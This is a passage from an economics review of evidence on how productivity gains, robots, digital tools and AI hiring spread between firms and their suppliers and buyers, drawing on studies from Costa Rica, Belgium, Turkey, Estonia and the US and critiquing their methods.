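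Amiti and colleagues had records of each supplier's sales to all its buyers, so they could estimate how much of its growth came from the supplier itself and how much from growth at its buyers. When they held the supplier's own part constant, the estimated productivity gain from supplying a multinational fell from 6.1% to 4.6%, and the gain from supplying a very large buyer fell from 5.2% to 3.5%. The 6.1% figure is below the main estimate because the method leaves out firms with no sales the year before. They regard the reduced figures as lower bounds, because a contract with such a buyer can raise a supplier's sales to others, and the method removes that growth as well.

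The method can't account for a change that concerns only one buyer and one supplier. Suppose a brake-parts maker installs cameras in the hope of winning a particular carmaker's business. The cameras raise its productivity and it wins the contract, but the carmaker has taught it nothing. This would still be a form of buyer pressure, because the carmaker influenced the decision to install the cameras.

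Amiti and colleagues also looked at buyers that had only just become superstars, for instance because a foreign company had bought them. In these cases, the new trade link is more likely to result from a change at the buyer. The suppliers' gains were about as large as before, but the buyer still chose which suppliers to take on. Together, these tests make it unlikely that selection explains the whole gain, though it may well explain a quarter or a third of it.

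### Demand, scale and prices

Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues tested whether a large order makes a supplier more productive regardless of who places it. They repeated the event study for firms that first sold to the government, a large domestic company or a domestic exporter, and compared them with multinationals' suppliers that had similar traits and a similar first contract. The productivity gains from selling to the other buyers were smaller and lasted only about two years.

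In Belgium, the equivalent test uses buyers in the bottom fifth of firms by sales. Winning one of these as a major buyer had no effect on the supplier's productivity, even when the typical sale was as large as a typical first sale to one of the country's largest firms. The test is limited because it leaves out the almost 80% of Belgian firms between the bottom fifth and the top 0.1%, so it doesn't show what happens when a supplier wins a contract from an ordinary medium-sized firm. A very small buyer may also be less likely to keep ordering.

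The two studies disagree about large domestic buyers. In Costa Rica, selling to these buyers brought suppliers no lasting gain, so they could be used to show the effect of extra demand alone. In Belgium, very large firms that were neither multinationals nor major exporters raised their suppliers' productivity by almost 9%, about as much as multinationals did. Amiti and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that Costa Rica has hardly any very large, purely domestic firms. If so, suppliers' gains depend on how advanced the buyer is, and foreign ownership is only a sign of that in a small developing economy.

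Growth alone is a weak explanation for these suppliers' productivity gains, because Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues estimate that a Costa Rican firm that doubles all its inputs gets less than twice the output.

Harder work is a more plausible explanation, at least at first. On the four standard measures, well over half of the Costa Rican gain had appeared by the end of the calendar year of the first sale. That is very fast for learning a new technology, given that Toyota's projects with American suppliers took at least eight months each. In a survey of Costa Rican suppliers, 27% said their existing staff had worked harder. Most of the Belgian gain came in the calendar year after the first sale, which fits learning better, though a new manager's reforms could take about as long.

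Neither study has data on prices, so a supplier that charged more would look more productive. Amiti and colleagues estimate that suppliers' markups of price over cost fell by 1% to 2% after the first sale to a superstar, and markups in Costa Rica stayed flat or fell. These estimates come from company accounts and rest on assumptions about how firms produce. But the Costa Rican survey supports them, since most of the suppliers interviewed in person had made deals with multinationals at a loss, particularly early on.

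### What passed from buyer to supplier

Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues surveyed 106 suppliers and 58 multinationals in 2018. Of the multinationals, 69% said they gave new suppliers explicit support, mainly through blueprints or product details and visits in both directions. Only 44% of suppliers said they had received any. Buyer and supplier also disagreed about training in the Bangladeshi supply chain.

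Among the suppliers, 62% had widened their product range, especially with higher-quality goods and services, 50% had improved their management and organisation, and 44% had hired more highly skilled workers. One owner compared the experience to "being thrown into the water without knowing how to swim", and suppliers said most of the effort of adapting fell to them. The answers describe a mixture of information transfer and buyer pressure, and much of what changed was management rather than technology. Introducing a quality management system, for example, does not necessarily involve new software. The suppliers were also looking back over several years and knew how the relationship had turned out.

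The Belgian study has no survey, but it shows that the buyer's technology matters. Supplying a very large firm with high research spending raised productivity by about 12%, compared with about 7% for supplying other very large firms. Gains also tended to be larger when the buyer spent more of its budget on information technology or employed more graduates. This is the best evidence in either study that technology is part of what passes between the firms, but it isn't conclusive, because research-intensive firms may also be better managed or more demanding.

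A supplier that learns a method from a multinational should still benefit from it after the relationship ends. In Belgium, suppliers whose relationship with a multinational continued gained 11.2%, and those whose relationship later ended kept a gain of 6.4%. That remaining gain is consistent with learning and hard to explain by the buyer's demand alone. But the relationships may not have ended at random, since a multinational is more likely to drop a supplier that is doing badly.

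Some of the benefits have little to do with how the supplier makes its products. Belgian suppliers to a multinational gained an average of 1.2 new buyers among the multinational's own customers, compared with about 0.25 expected by chance. In Costa Rica, 78% of suppliers said that selling to one multinational made it easier to sell to others, mostly because the others trusted them more. Reputation and introductions could explain much of the growth in sales to other buyers, but they explain higher productivity less well.

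Both studies cover only one direction, from buyer to supplier. Amiti and colleagues considered testing whether firms also improve when they start to buy from a multinational, but they would have had to discard 98.5% of their observations, mostly because nearly every Belgian firm was already buying from a multinational when the records began.

### Jobs in emerging technologies

Bastos, Stapleton and colleagues come closer to measuring technology itself in *Firm Networks and Global Technology Diffusion* (2024), a World Bank working paper. They combined nearly all online job advertisements in 17 countries from 2014 to 2022 with data on multinationals' affiliates and on links between firms. They tracked how jobs related to emerging technologies spread from the places where those technologies originated.

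About a third of the advertisements for such jobs came from Fortune 500 companies (the largest American firms by revenue) or their affiliates, buyers, suppliers and innovation partners. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all job advertisements these firms placed, since they include some of the world's largest employers and many of their trading partners.

The more informative result is that firms that had already been buyers or innovation partners of establishments in a technology's place of origin later increased their hiring for that technology faster. Links between separate companies were particularly important, and geographical distance did not explain the pattern. For buyers, this means the technology moved downstream, opposite to the direction the Costa Rican and Belgian studies examined. It could have arrived in a product that the buyer then needed staff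 to run.

Sorting remains a possible explanation even though the links came first, because firms that buy from suppliers in a technological centre may be the kind that adopt early anyway. A linked establishment in such a place may not use the technology itself, and job advertisements are only a proxy for use.

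## Advanced technologies and digital tools in firm-to-firm transaction records

The data for Costa Rica and Belgium show which firms traded with each other but not which technologies they used, and job advertisements show only that a firm wants people who can run a technology. Two other teams have combined tax records of trade between firms with more direct records of technology. Bilgin and colleagues followed the customers of Turkish firms that had installed industrial robots. *Digital and green spillovers across firm-level production networks in Estonia* (Criscuolo, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2025) examines whether digital tools and energy savings spread between trading partners.

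The effects seem to run in opposite directions in Turkey and Estonia. Robots at Turkish suppliers made their buyers more productive, while digital tools in Estonia spread mostly from buyers to their suppliers.

### Robots at Turkish suppliers

Bilgin and colleagues combined three sets of Turkish records. Value-added-tax returns show which firms sell to each other, customs declarations show what they import, and employment records show how many people they employ and what they pay them. Robots have their own customs code, so a firm's first robot import can serve as its adoption date. The declaration also gives the robot's country of origin and price, which Bilgin and colleagues use as signs of its quality.

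Import records miss robots that a factory buys from a domestic supplier. Many factories use an integrator, a firm that designs a robot installation, obtains the robot and sets it up. In *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that integrators in Hungary are critical in getting automation to small and medium-sized firms. If the integrator imports the robot, a researcher relying on customs records would count the integrator as the adopter and the factory as a firm without robots.

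Counting integrators as robot adopters is a worse error in a study of supply chains than in a study of single firms. If a factory buys robots from an integrator and becomes more productive, it will appear to have benefited from its supplier's use of robots. Researchers who use customs records have to exclude integrators and other resellers from the adopters, or they will mistake ordinary robot purchases for an effect on trading partners.

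To isolate the effect of a supplier's robots, Bilgin and colleagues combined trade links that already existed, event studies that allow for different adoption dates, and recentred exposure. Fixing the links matters because robots probably change who buys from a firm. Koymen Ozer, Lo Turco and Maggioni (2025), in *Automation Imports and Upgrading in Firm Production Networks*, studied Turkish manufacturers from 2009 to 2020 and found that those importing automation equipment improved their products and charged less for a given level of quality. Such a firm is likely to attract new and more demanding buyers. If the list of buyers could change, the buyers' average productivity might rise after the supplier adopted robots even if no individual buyer had improved.

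Bilgin and colleagues followed the same buyer-supplier pairs every year, so their sample leaves out any pair that split up because the supplier's robots did not benefit the buyer.

Recentring needs an assumption about which other suppliers might have bought robots instead. The 2026 paper *Social Learning among Urban Manufacturing Firms* applies the method to a lottery, which makes that assumption unnecessary. Researchers gave energy-saving motors to randomly chosen leather-goods makers in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Having more recipients within 500 metres than the lottery would produce on average had a robust positive effect. The experiment covers neighbours rather than trading partners, but the lottery removes the concern that the firms that got motors were already different.

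Robots were not randomly assigned to Turkish suppliers. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, found that French firms tend to import robots after a period of growth. Suppliers often grow because their buyers are growing, so a thriving carmaker may lead its parts maker to buy robots. If the carmaker's productivity then rises for unrelated reasons, the robots will seem to have caused it. An event study can't detect this error if a new car model raised the carmaker's orders and its productivity in the same year.

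### What the buyers gained

Bilgin and colleagues describe the productivity gains among the adopters' buyers as sizeable. Firms with no direct link to the adopter, such as its buyers' buyers, also gained. The gains varied with a firm's size and with how well connected it is in the network (its centrality).

Two comparisons make a shared cause, such as a boom in car making, less likely. Buyers had no similar gain when their suppliers raised capital per worker generally rather than adopting robots. A boom should lead suppliers to buy ordinary machines as well as robots, so if it explained the buyers' gains, those gains should appear after both kinds of investment. Firms with neither a direct nor an indirect link to a robot adopter also had no such gain. This second comparison is less persuasive because most firms in a production network are connected within a few steps, so those without even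 an indirect link are likely to be small and unusual.

It is less clear how robots at one firm could make another more productive. In January 2026, at the American Economic Association session *Technology Diffusion and Firm Networks*, Bilgin and colleagues presented better inputs as the explanation. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they suggested that knowledge passes between the firms and leads buyers to reorganise.

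The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose an adopting supplier provides a share $s$ of the buyer's materials, and robots raise the quality of its goods by a proportion $g$ at an unchanged price. The buyer's materials are then worth about $s \times g$ more than its accounts suggest. In the productivity formula given earlier, where $c$ is the weight on materials, measured productivity rises by about

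$$\Delta \ln A \approx c\,s\,g.$$

If $c$ is 0.6 and quality rises by 10%, a buyer that gets 5% of its materials from the adopter gains 0.3%, and one that gets half its materials there gains 3%. So if better inputs explain buyers' gains, those gains should grow in proportion to the share of materials bought from the adopter. Gains from knowledge don't depend on that share in the same way, because a carmaker's engineers can copy the layout of a supplier's robot line after one visit, however few parts they buy from it.

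Bilgin and colleagues found that buyers who rely more on an adopter's inputs do not systematically gain more, which is why they turned to knowledge as an explanation. But the quality of a cheap part may matter far more than its share of the buyer's budget suggests, because a faulty one can stop a whole assembly line. A buyer that gets half its materials from one supplier may also have little bargaining power, which would let the supplier raise its price and keep much of the benefit. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that robots raised French firms' productivity but had only a weak effect on their sales, which they took as a sign that adopters may not pass on all their savings.

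Other results suggest that buyers gain mainly through better inputs. Buyers gained more when their suppliers' robots were of higher quality. Koymen Ozer and colleagues found that automation benefited adopters' buyers but found no significant effect on adopters' suppliers. Engineers can talk to suppliers as easily as to buyers, so if knowledge were the main route, suppliers should have gained too. This one-way pattern seems to be stronger evidence than the missing relation with input exposure, which could also result from errors in measuring exposure. But most of these findings concern the benefits of a technology rather than its diffusion, because a carmaker that merely receives better castings has not adopted a robot.

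### Rivals with the same customers

The "rivalry" in the paper's title is between firms that share customers. Suppose two brake-parts makers supply the same carmaker. One installs robots, and the carmaker moves orders to it. The other supplier loses 10% of its sales but can cut its workers, machines and materials by only 6%. If the weights on those inputs add up to one, its measured productivity falls by about 4%, even though it makes each part the same way as before.

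If the two parts makers instead share a steel supplier and that supplier installs robots, both get better steel and neither gains an advantage over the other.

A supplier can also compete with its own buyer. A maker of brake pads may sell pads to an assembler and complete brakes to the carmaker that the assembler serves. If the pad maker adopts robots, it becomes both a better supplier to the assembler and a tougher competitor. Bilgin and colleagues found that the effect of a connected firm's robots turned negative when the two firms shared a customer base. They describe the harm from competitors' adoption of robots as short-run.

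*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the benefits of a firm's research to other firms from the harm to its competitors. It measured how close American firms were in the technologies they worked on and, separately, in the products they sold. It used changes in federal and state tax incentives to find increases in research that didn't simply reflect a firm's good prospects. The benefits outweighed the harm by so much that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. A comparable test for robots could use a subsidy that reached some suppliers but not their buyers or competitors.

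In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed Dutch firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Here too, when a firm adopted robots, employment at competing firms fell, although wages at those competitors rose. Adopters had been hiring people with greater earnings potential even before they adopted robots, which is further evidence that firms that buy robots are already changing in other ways.

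### Do Turkish firms copy their partners' robots?

In October 2025, Bilgin and colleagues reported that firms were more likely to install robots when their suppliers or buyers had, especially if those partners were technologically advanced. Firms were also more likely to install robots when their competitors had, which the researchers attribute to "arms races".

An experiment in Italy supports the idea of arms races. According to UCLA Anderson Review, researchers working with the Bank of Italy built it into the bank's survey of firms, and factories that learned they were behind their competitors in robotics went on to install or upgrade robots. The experiment tested how firms respond to competitors, so it doesn't show whether they also copy their suppliers and buyers.

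The evidence that firms adopt technologies because their trading partners do is weaker than the evidence that partners' adoption affects firms' productivity. Bilgin and colleagues found that adoption by a firm's suppliers, buyers and competitors all predicted its own adoption, but a fall in robot prices would produce the same pattern. The performance results are harder to explain by a shared cause such as a boom, which would help both firms whose suppliers adopt and firms whose competitors adopt. In Turkey, firms gained when their suppliers adopted and lost when their competitors did.

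Some shocks in Turkey also affected trading partners together. Between 2012 and 2019, fibre-optic cables reached the country's provinces at different times. *Breaking invisible barriers*, a study of how this affected firms' choice of suppliers, argues that two firms can work together remotely only if both have fast internet. A buyer and a supplier in two newly connected provinces might therefore modernise in the same years even if neither influenced the other. Controlling for national trends would not account for such a shock.

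### Digital tools in Estonia

The Estonian study also uses value-added-tax records. The OECD's *How tax data unlocks new insights for industrial policy* (2025) explains that every registered business in Estonia has to report its transactions above €1,000 a month, so the records cover almost all of the country's significant trade links. Criscuolo and colleagues joined these records to surveys of how intensively firms use digital technology.

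Digital intensity is a matter of degree. A firm becomes more digital by adding tools to those it already has, so there is no single adoption date to build an event study around, as there is with a firm's first robot import. Surveys also reach only some firms, and comparing two partners directly requires answers from both. If a survey reached one firm in five at random, it would cover both ends of only one trade link in 25.

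These tools mostly predate the recent spread of AI. The event that Criscuolo and colleagues study took place in 2020, while Russo, Mollins and Rispal report that 23.4% of Estonian enterprises used AI in 2025, up from around 14% a year earlier.

The most central firms in the Estonian network are also the most digital. Criscuolo and colleagues find that this holds among firms of the same sector and size, and after accounting for capital intensity and output per worker. Good digital systems also help a firm find and manage partners, so the pattern doesn't show that partners made each other digital. *Digital renaissance amidst crisis*, which uses other firm-to-firm trade data, found that more digital firms gained trading partners during the pandemic and dealt with partners further away. A study of the pandemic that let trading links change would therefore confuse partners' influence on a firm's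 digital tools with the effect of those tools on which partners it has.

The network also has a few very central firms, according to an earlier paper by the same team, *Estonia's firm-level production network* (Criscuolo, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2024). Each central firm's many partners become exposed together, so they don't count as independent evidence.

Criscuolo and colleagues used the 2018 reform of the EU's Emissions Trading System and the 2020 pandemic to study changes over time. The trading system is a carbon market in which power stations and heavy industry need permits for their emissions. They found that digital technology spread mostly upstream, but also downstream. Energy productivity, or output per unit of energy, spread only downstream. In both cases, the firms that started behind caught up with the leaders.

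Criscuolo and colleagues think the energy result probably reflects prices. The carbon-market reform made permits more expensive, and a supplier that needs many of them can pass on part of the cost. Its buyers then have a reason to waste less energy and so get more output from each unit of energy, but the supplier may have adopted nothing itself and taught them nothing. The effect would run only downstream because a buyer that saves energy does not change what its suppliers pay for theirs. This is a real effect of trade links, but it isn't the diffusion of a technology from one firm to another.

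### A shock that hit every firm

*Dual-Channel Technology Diffusion* also uses the pandemic as an event. The carbon-market reform affected some firms much more directly than others, but the pandemic affected all of them, so an event study can't compare firms that experienced it with firms that didn't. Researchers can instead compare firms whose partners were already highly digital with firms whose partners were not. The premise is that lockdowns gave every firm a reason to reconsider its tools, and the comparison tests whether those with digital partners then changed more.

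This comparison removes effects that were the same for all firms, such as those of a general move to remote work, but not effects that varied with the kind of partners a firm had. One source of this variation was how much digital technology the firm already used. *Digital adoption during COVID-19*, a study of 20 European countries, found that large, productive firms that already used a lot of digital technology were the most likely to add more in the first two years of the crisis.

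If digital firms add new tools more often and also tend to trade with each other, partners can appear to influence adoption when they don't. Suppose that partners have no influence, and that 40% of digital firms add a new tool in 2020, against 20% of other firms. Suppose also that 70% of firms with digital buyers are digital themselves, compared with 30% of firms without such buyers. Then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34% of firms with digital buyers add a tool, against 26% of the rest. Having digital buyers appears to raise adoption by 8 percentage points, even though it has no effect. Comparing only firms that were equally digital beforehand removes this bias to the extent that the survey measures digital use accurately.

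The pandemic's economic damage also spread between trading partners. Green, Guillouet and Lalanne (2025), in *The transmission of foreign shocks to the Estonian production network*, traced an early Covid shock that cut Estonian importers' foreign purchases and domestic sales by 6% each. The importers' domestic buyers then lost 5% of their sales, and their domestic suppliers lost 7%. A supplier that loses sales may open an online shop, or it may cancel a software order to save money. Either change in its digital plans would result from the shock to its buyer, not from the buyer's use of digital tools.

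Some features of the Estonian results are hard to explain by a common shock alone. If a bakery and the supermarket it supplies both go online because of a lockdown, each comes to resemble the other equally. A common shock should therefore produce much the same pattern in both directions, but Criscuolo and colleagues found a stronger one upstream. The damage was slightly worse upstream, at 7% of sales against 5% downstream, a gap that looks too small to explain much of the difference.

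Less digital firms are catching up, which also counts against the story in the numerical example, where digital firms pull further ahead. But a firm that already has cloud storage, online sales and video calls can't add them again, so a survey with a fixed list of tools will show other firms catching up whatever their partners do. It is more useful to compare two firms that start with equally few digital tools, one with digital buyers and one without.

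The pandemic alone can't separate partners' influence from a common shock. The difference between buyer-to-supplier and supplier-to-buyer effects is better evidence than the timing. A stronger test would need something that pushed some buyers to go digital without directly affecting their suppliers. It would also help to compare real partners with placebo partners, which are similar firms that a supplier doesn't trade with. If a bakery changed as much as its supermarket's other suppliers, but no more than bakeries that supply similar shops, it was probably responding to the lockdown.

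### Why the directions differ

The Turkish and Estonian results conflict less when benefits and adoption are considered separately. The dash in the table marks an effect outside Bilgin and colleagues' main question.

| Study | Outcome | Effect on a firm's buyers | Effect on a firm's suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilgin and colleagues | Productivity after robot adoption | Rises | – |
| Bilgin and colleagues | Robot adoption | More likely | More likely |
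| Koymen Ozer and colleagues | Benefits of imported automation | Positive | None significant |
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Digital technology | Spreads, less strongly | Spreads, more strongly |
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Energy productivity | Spreads | Does not spread |

Robot adoption in Turkey is associated with adoption by both suppliers and buyers, much as digital technology spreads in both directions in Estonia. The strictly downstream results concern better goods in Turkey and more expensive energy in Estonia. Part of the apparent contrast therefore comes from study design. Bilgin and colleagues set out to measure how a supplier's technology affects its buyers, so their main results could hardly have shown effects on suppliers.

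National differences can't be the whole explanation either, because the direction of the effects varies within each country. The Estonian researchers found different directions for digital technology and energy using the same network. This also makes it less likely that a flaw in the tax records creates the upstream effects. However, the two results come from different events, and the carbon-market reform affected a particular group of firms first.

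The nature of the technology probably explains more. Many digital tools connect two firms, whereas a robot stays in the supplier's factory and only the parts it makes reach the buyer. A supermarket that wants to send its orders electronically needs suppliers that can receive them, and it can make this a condition of doing business, but a bakery can rarely impose a system on a supermarket. Upstream diffusion in Estonia therefore seems to come from the same mixture of compatibility and buyer pressure that spread barcodes among American manufacturers. If so, some of this adoption may be as superficial as the tagging of cases for Walmart. A supplier can truthfully tell a survey that it handles electronic orders even if a clerk retypes each one into a spreadsheet.

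The Estonian records may also understate how much digital technology passes from suppliers to buyers. Firms get a lot of it from software companies, but the data leave out purchases below the reporting threshold, such as a €50 monthly subscription, and purchases from foreign companies, such as a bakery's American accounting program.

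## AI hiring among US buyers and their suppliers

Tax records show which firms trade with each other, but not whether they use AI. For listed American firms, researchers instead use online career profiles, which show roughly how many people with AI skills each firm employs. Two studies have used these counts to follow buyers and suppliers through the 2010s. Both found that suppliers hired more AI staff after their buyers had moved into AI, but the researchers give quite different reasons.

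### Counting AI specialists

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, built the best-known version of this measure from 180 million job advertisements and the career histories of 535 million people. They started with machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, and scored every other skill by how often advertisements that ask for it also ask for one of these three. An advertisement's score is the average score of the skills it lists. If deep learning scores 0.9, Python 0.3 and bookkeeping 0, a job that requires all three scores 0.4.

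A person in the career histories counts as an AI worker if one of the highest-scoring skills appears in the title or description of a job they held, or in a patent, publication or award from that job. The share of AI jobs grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018.

A count of specialists shows which firms can build AI, but a firm can use AI without building any. The parts maker in the earlier example could buy cameras with the inspection software already installed, hire no specialists, and look like a firm without AI. A firm that pays a consultancy to build its models could be missed in the same way. The count can also include firms that don't use AI, because a firm may hire a data scientist for a project and drop it before anyone uses the result. People also write their own profiles, and an analyst has some reason to relabel old statistical work as AI once AI becomes fashionable.

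Babina and colleagues' results barely changed when they added the use of outside AI software to their measure. That is reassuring for their question of whether firms that invest in AI grow faster, but less so for research on supply chains, where the buyer is often a large company with its own research department and the supplier a smaller firm that would rather purchase a tool than build one. If suppliers get AI mainly by purchasing tools, a count of AI specialists misses much of the diffusion between them and their buyers.

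The same study suggests that a shared labour market can make partners' AI hiring rise together. Firms that had long recruited from universities with strong AI research found it easier to hire AI staff once those universities began to train more of them.

### Buyers hire first, suppliers a year later

In *Artificial Intelligence Along the Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper since accepted by a journal, Cen, Han and colleagues used career data from Revelio Labs, a workforce-analytics firm, to count AI hires at listed US firms from 2009 to 2019. When a main buyer hired more AI staff, its suppliers did the same the following year, according to *Beyond cargo, supply chain also transfers AI*, an article from CUHK Business School, where two of the four researchers work. Market-wide and industry trends didn't account for the pattern.

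A one-year lead is weak evidence on its own, because large firms may respond sooner than small ones to the same change, such as cheaper computing. Ling Cen, the lead researcher, says the downstream firms in these data are typically large industry leaders with direct access to customer data, and that downstream industries adopted AI much faster. Babina and colleagues also found that AI investment grew more at firms that were already large.

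Cen and colleagues' placebo test addresses much of this problem. They replaced the real suppliers with firms that had no earlier connection to the buyer, and found that the buyer's AI hiring had no effect on AI hiring at these firms. If small firms simply trailed large ones, placebo suppliers of the same size as the real ones should have trailed the buyer too. The test also helps rule out a fashion for AI within the suppliers' industry as the explanation, as long as the placebo firms come from that industry.

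Comparing real suppliers with placebo suppliers can't rule out a shock specific to the product that a buyer and its real supplier both help make. Suppose face recognition becomes good enough to unlock a phone. The phone maker hires AI engineers to write the software, and a year later its camera supplier hires some to improve depth sensing. A placebo supplier of the same size in the same industry makes doorbell cameras and hires no AI engineers. The test would show an effect only for the real supplier, even if the phone maker and its supplier had each read about the advance independently.

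Cen gives Foxconn, which supplies Apple and Nvidia, as an example of diffusion. Foxconn has gone from labour-intensive assembly to making AI-driven electric vehicles and the servers that house Nvidia's chips. It may have learned a good deal from Nvidia, but a worldwide rush to buy AI computing gives both companies a reason to hire AI staff, so the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

To address this problem, Cen and colleagues used random variation in buyers' hiring. American firms apply for H-1B visas to employ skilled foreigners, and the government holds a lottery when applications exceed the quota. If two buyers submit the same number of applications, the one that wins more visas can hire more people for reasons unrelated to its products. If its suppliers then hire more AI staff, a shared product shock is not the explanation. The researchers conclude that buyers' hiring has a causal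 effect on their suppliers' AI hiring.

The visa lottery is a much stronger design than the one-year lead, provided the comparison adjusts for the number of applications, much as recentred exposure adjusts for the number of suppliers. But the visas may also help the buyer in ways unrelated to AI. If the new engineers let it launch a product sooner, its suppliers get larger orders and can afford to hire. The lottery is therefore better evidence that the buyer influenced its suppliers than that it passed AI know-how to them.

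### Learning or catering

Cen and colleagues consider two reasons why suppliers might follow their buyers in adopting AI. In learning, suppliers pick up AI methods through routine dealings with a more advanced buyer. In catering, they adopt AI to keep a buyer that has embraced it. Catering is a form of buyer pressure, so it should depend on the buyer's bargaining power. Learning should depend on how much contact the firms have and on their relative size, because a very large firm's methods may not suit a small one. The researchers conclude that learning is the main driver and that suppliers mostly adopt AI to improve their own operations.

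Much of the evidence for learning comes from people who change jobs. Suppliers that hired managers from their main buyer adopted notably more AI. The researchers attribute this to managers knowing what the whole company is doing, whereas ordinary employees may know little about AI unless they work on it. This fits Cardoza and colleagues' finding that workers often move between trading partners.

Two problems weaken the result somewhat. A supplier may hire a manager from a buyer with an AI team because it has already decided to build its own, in which case the hire did not prompt the decision. Anyone with AI skills who moves to the supplier also adds to its AI headcount, so part of the link comes from counting the people who moved.

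Hiring from an advanced firm also doesn't guarantee that its methods will work elsewhere. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) traced AI workers' moves among more than 16,000 American firms from 2010 to 2023. Firms that hired AI staff from firms that had invested in AI saw significant productivity gains when the old employer had few layers of management and developed products through quick prototypes and experiments. Staff from other firms brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think that people in flat, experimental firms become generalists who have seen what goes wrong when a model is used on real data. The study isn't limited to trading partners, but it suggests that a supplier may learn less from a large, hierarchical buyer than the buyer's number of AI staff would imply.

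The other main evidence for learning comes from distance. The link between a buyer's AI hiring and its supplier's was stronger when the two were close together, and it weakened after a buyer moved further away. The moves are useful evidence because they make it harder for staff to visit each other while the pair of firms stays the same.

But a buyer that moves also starts to recruit in a different labour market. If the two firms' AI hiring had risen and fallen together because both recruited from the same university, it would also diverge after the move. Researchers could check whether the buyer's AI hiring also stops resembling that of firms near its old site that it never traded with. If it does, the cause is probably the labour market.

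Counting AI staff may also bias the results towards learning over catering. Many of Walmart's suppliers met its demand for radio tags with as little effort as possible. A supplier whose buyer demands AI can do the same by subscribing to a tool and mentioning it at the next review, without hiring a specialist. Staff counts miss this kind of catering almost completely, so they can't show that it was rare.

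Suppliers that hired AI staff after their buyers did were more likely to improve product quality and managed their costs better. CUHK Business School reports a 0.74% higher chance of better quality for each "standard increase" in AI hiring, presumably one standard deviation. This is a small gain. A supplier with a 20% chance of improving its quality would rise to 20.15%, or to 20.74% if the figure means percentage points. The hiring may also not have caused the gain, since well-run firms may be good at both hiring AI staff and improving quality.

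### Research papers as reassurance

In *Publishing to Coordinate*, Jiao, Zhang and Zheng (2025) think suppliers may hold back even when they know how to use AI, because they doubt that their buyers will stick with it.

Suppose a parts maker would have to spend 100 on AI staff and software tailored to one carmaker. The investment brings in 160 if the carmaker keeps to its AI plans, and 20 if it abandons them or changes supplier. If the parts maker puts the chance that the carmaker keeps to its plans at 50%, it expects 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 20 = 90 and doesn't invest. At 70%, it expects 118 and invests. A contract can't easily remove the risk, because nobody can specify what AI the carmaker will need in three years.

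Jiao and colleagues argue that research papers raise the supplier's estimate. By publishing AI research, a carmaker shows that it is serious about the technology and gives suppliers technical detail they can build on. Papers are also public, so a supplier that sees one knows that other suppliers can see it too. This matters when a supplier's investment pays off only if others also invest, because the supplier then needs to know that they have been reassured as well. It couldn't learn that from a private letter from the carmaker. Patents are public too, but they discourage other firms from using the technology, so by this argument they should reassure suppliers much less.

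However, publishing AI research commits a company to fairly little. Meta has published a great deal of it but still laid off more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025, as Wang and colleagues mention in passing. Much published research also has little to do with anything a supplier makes. Service companies, including software firms, produced 56% of the papers in Jiao and colleagues' data, and manufacturers produced 31%.

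The study covers listed American firms from 2014 to 2019, during which their yearly output of AI papers rose from 2,592 to 6,609. A paper counts as a company's if at least one author works there. The supply links come from FactSet Revere and the numbers of AI staff from Babina and colleagues. The main regression is

$$S_{i,t+1} = \beta P_{it} + \gamma' X_{it} + \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

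where $P_{it}$ is the number of AI papers that buyer $i$ published in year $t$, and $S_{i,t+1}$ is the average number of AI staff at its suppliers a year later. Both are on a scale that behaves like a logarithm but allows zeros, $\ln(x + \sqrt{x^2+1})$. $X_{it}$ includes the buyer's size, research spending and number of suppliers. In the fullest version it also includes the AI staff that the buyer and its suppliers already had.

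The estimate of $\beta$ in that version is 0.181. Multiplying it by one standard deviation of $P$, 0.384, gives about 0.07, which Jiao and colleagues convert into 7.1% more AI staff at suppliers. They use an average of 13.5 AI staff per supplier, so the increase is about one person at each.

AI hiring did not rise significantly afterward among the publishing firm's buyers, business partners or competitors. When the researchers put papers and AI patents into the same regression, only papers had a significant effect.

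### How firm the 7.1% is

Only 2.1% of the 43,137 yearly records, or about 900, include an AI paper. The standard deviation is therefore an odd unit, equal to about 0.4 of a paper for a firm that has never published. A first paper raises $P$ from zero to 0.88, which implies about 17% more AI staff at suppliers. That is a large effect for one paper, so the papers seem more likely to be a sign of some larger change at the buyer.

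The outcome is also an average over a changing set of suppliers. Suppose a buyer has two suppliers with ten AI staff each and signs up a cloud-computing company with 100. The average goes from 10 to 40, although no supplier has hired anyone. A firm that is turning to AI is quite likely to take on suppliers like this. In at least three quarters of the yearly records, the firm has no recorded supplier, so the average can also jump from zero just because FactSet finds one. Controlling for the number of suppliers doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which suppliers they are. Averaging over a list of suppliers fixed in 2014 would have been a better test.

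The regression has firm effects and year effects but no industry-by-year effects, so it doesn't control for a boom in one industry. For example, a boom in self-driving technology around 2016 might have led carmakers to start publishing research on it and their sensor suppliers to hire AI staff.

Jiao and colleagues answer that an industry boom should also have shown up among the buyer's competitors, partners and own buyers. This is a good answer for competitors, because they are in the same industry as the publishing firm and the estimate for them is almost exactly zero. But a boom could also occur in the industries that supply publishing firms. If chip makers all hired AI staff in 2017, average AI hiring would rise among the suppliers of every firm that buys chips, but not among competitors that make none. Fixed effects for each supplying industry in each year would address this.

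The comparisons with partners and patents are weaker than they look:

| Relation tested | Estimate | Probability of a result at least this far from zero by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and suppliers' AI staff | 0.181 | 1% |
| Papers and business partners' AI staff | 0.090 | 18% |
| Papers and own buyers' AI staff | −0.068 | 22% |
| Papers and competitors' AI staff | −0.004 | 92% |
| Papers and suppliers' AI staff, with patents included | 0.146 | 4% |
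| Patents and suppliers' AI staff, with papers included | 0.091 | 11% |

The estimate for patents is more than half as large as the one for papers in the same regression, and the margins of error are too wide to tell the two apart. The same goes for partners and suppliers. The data therefore can't establish whether patents have an effect.

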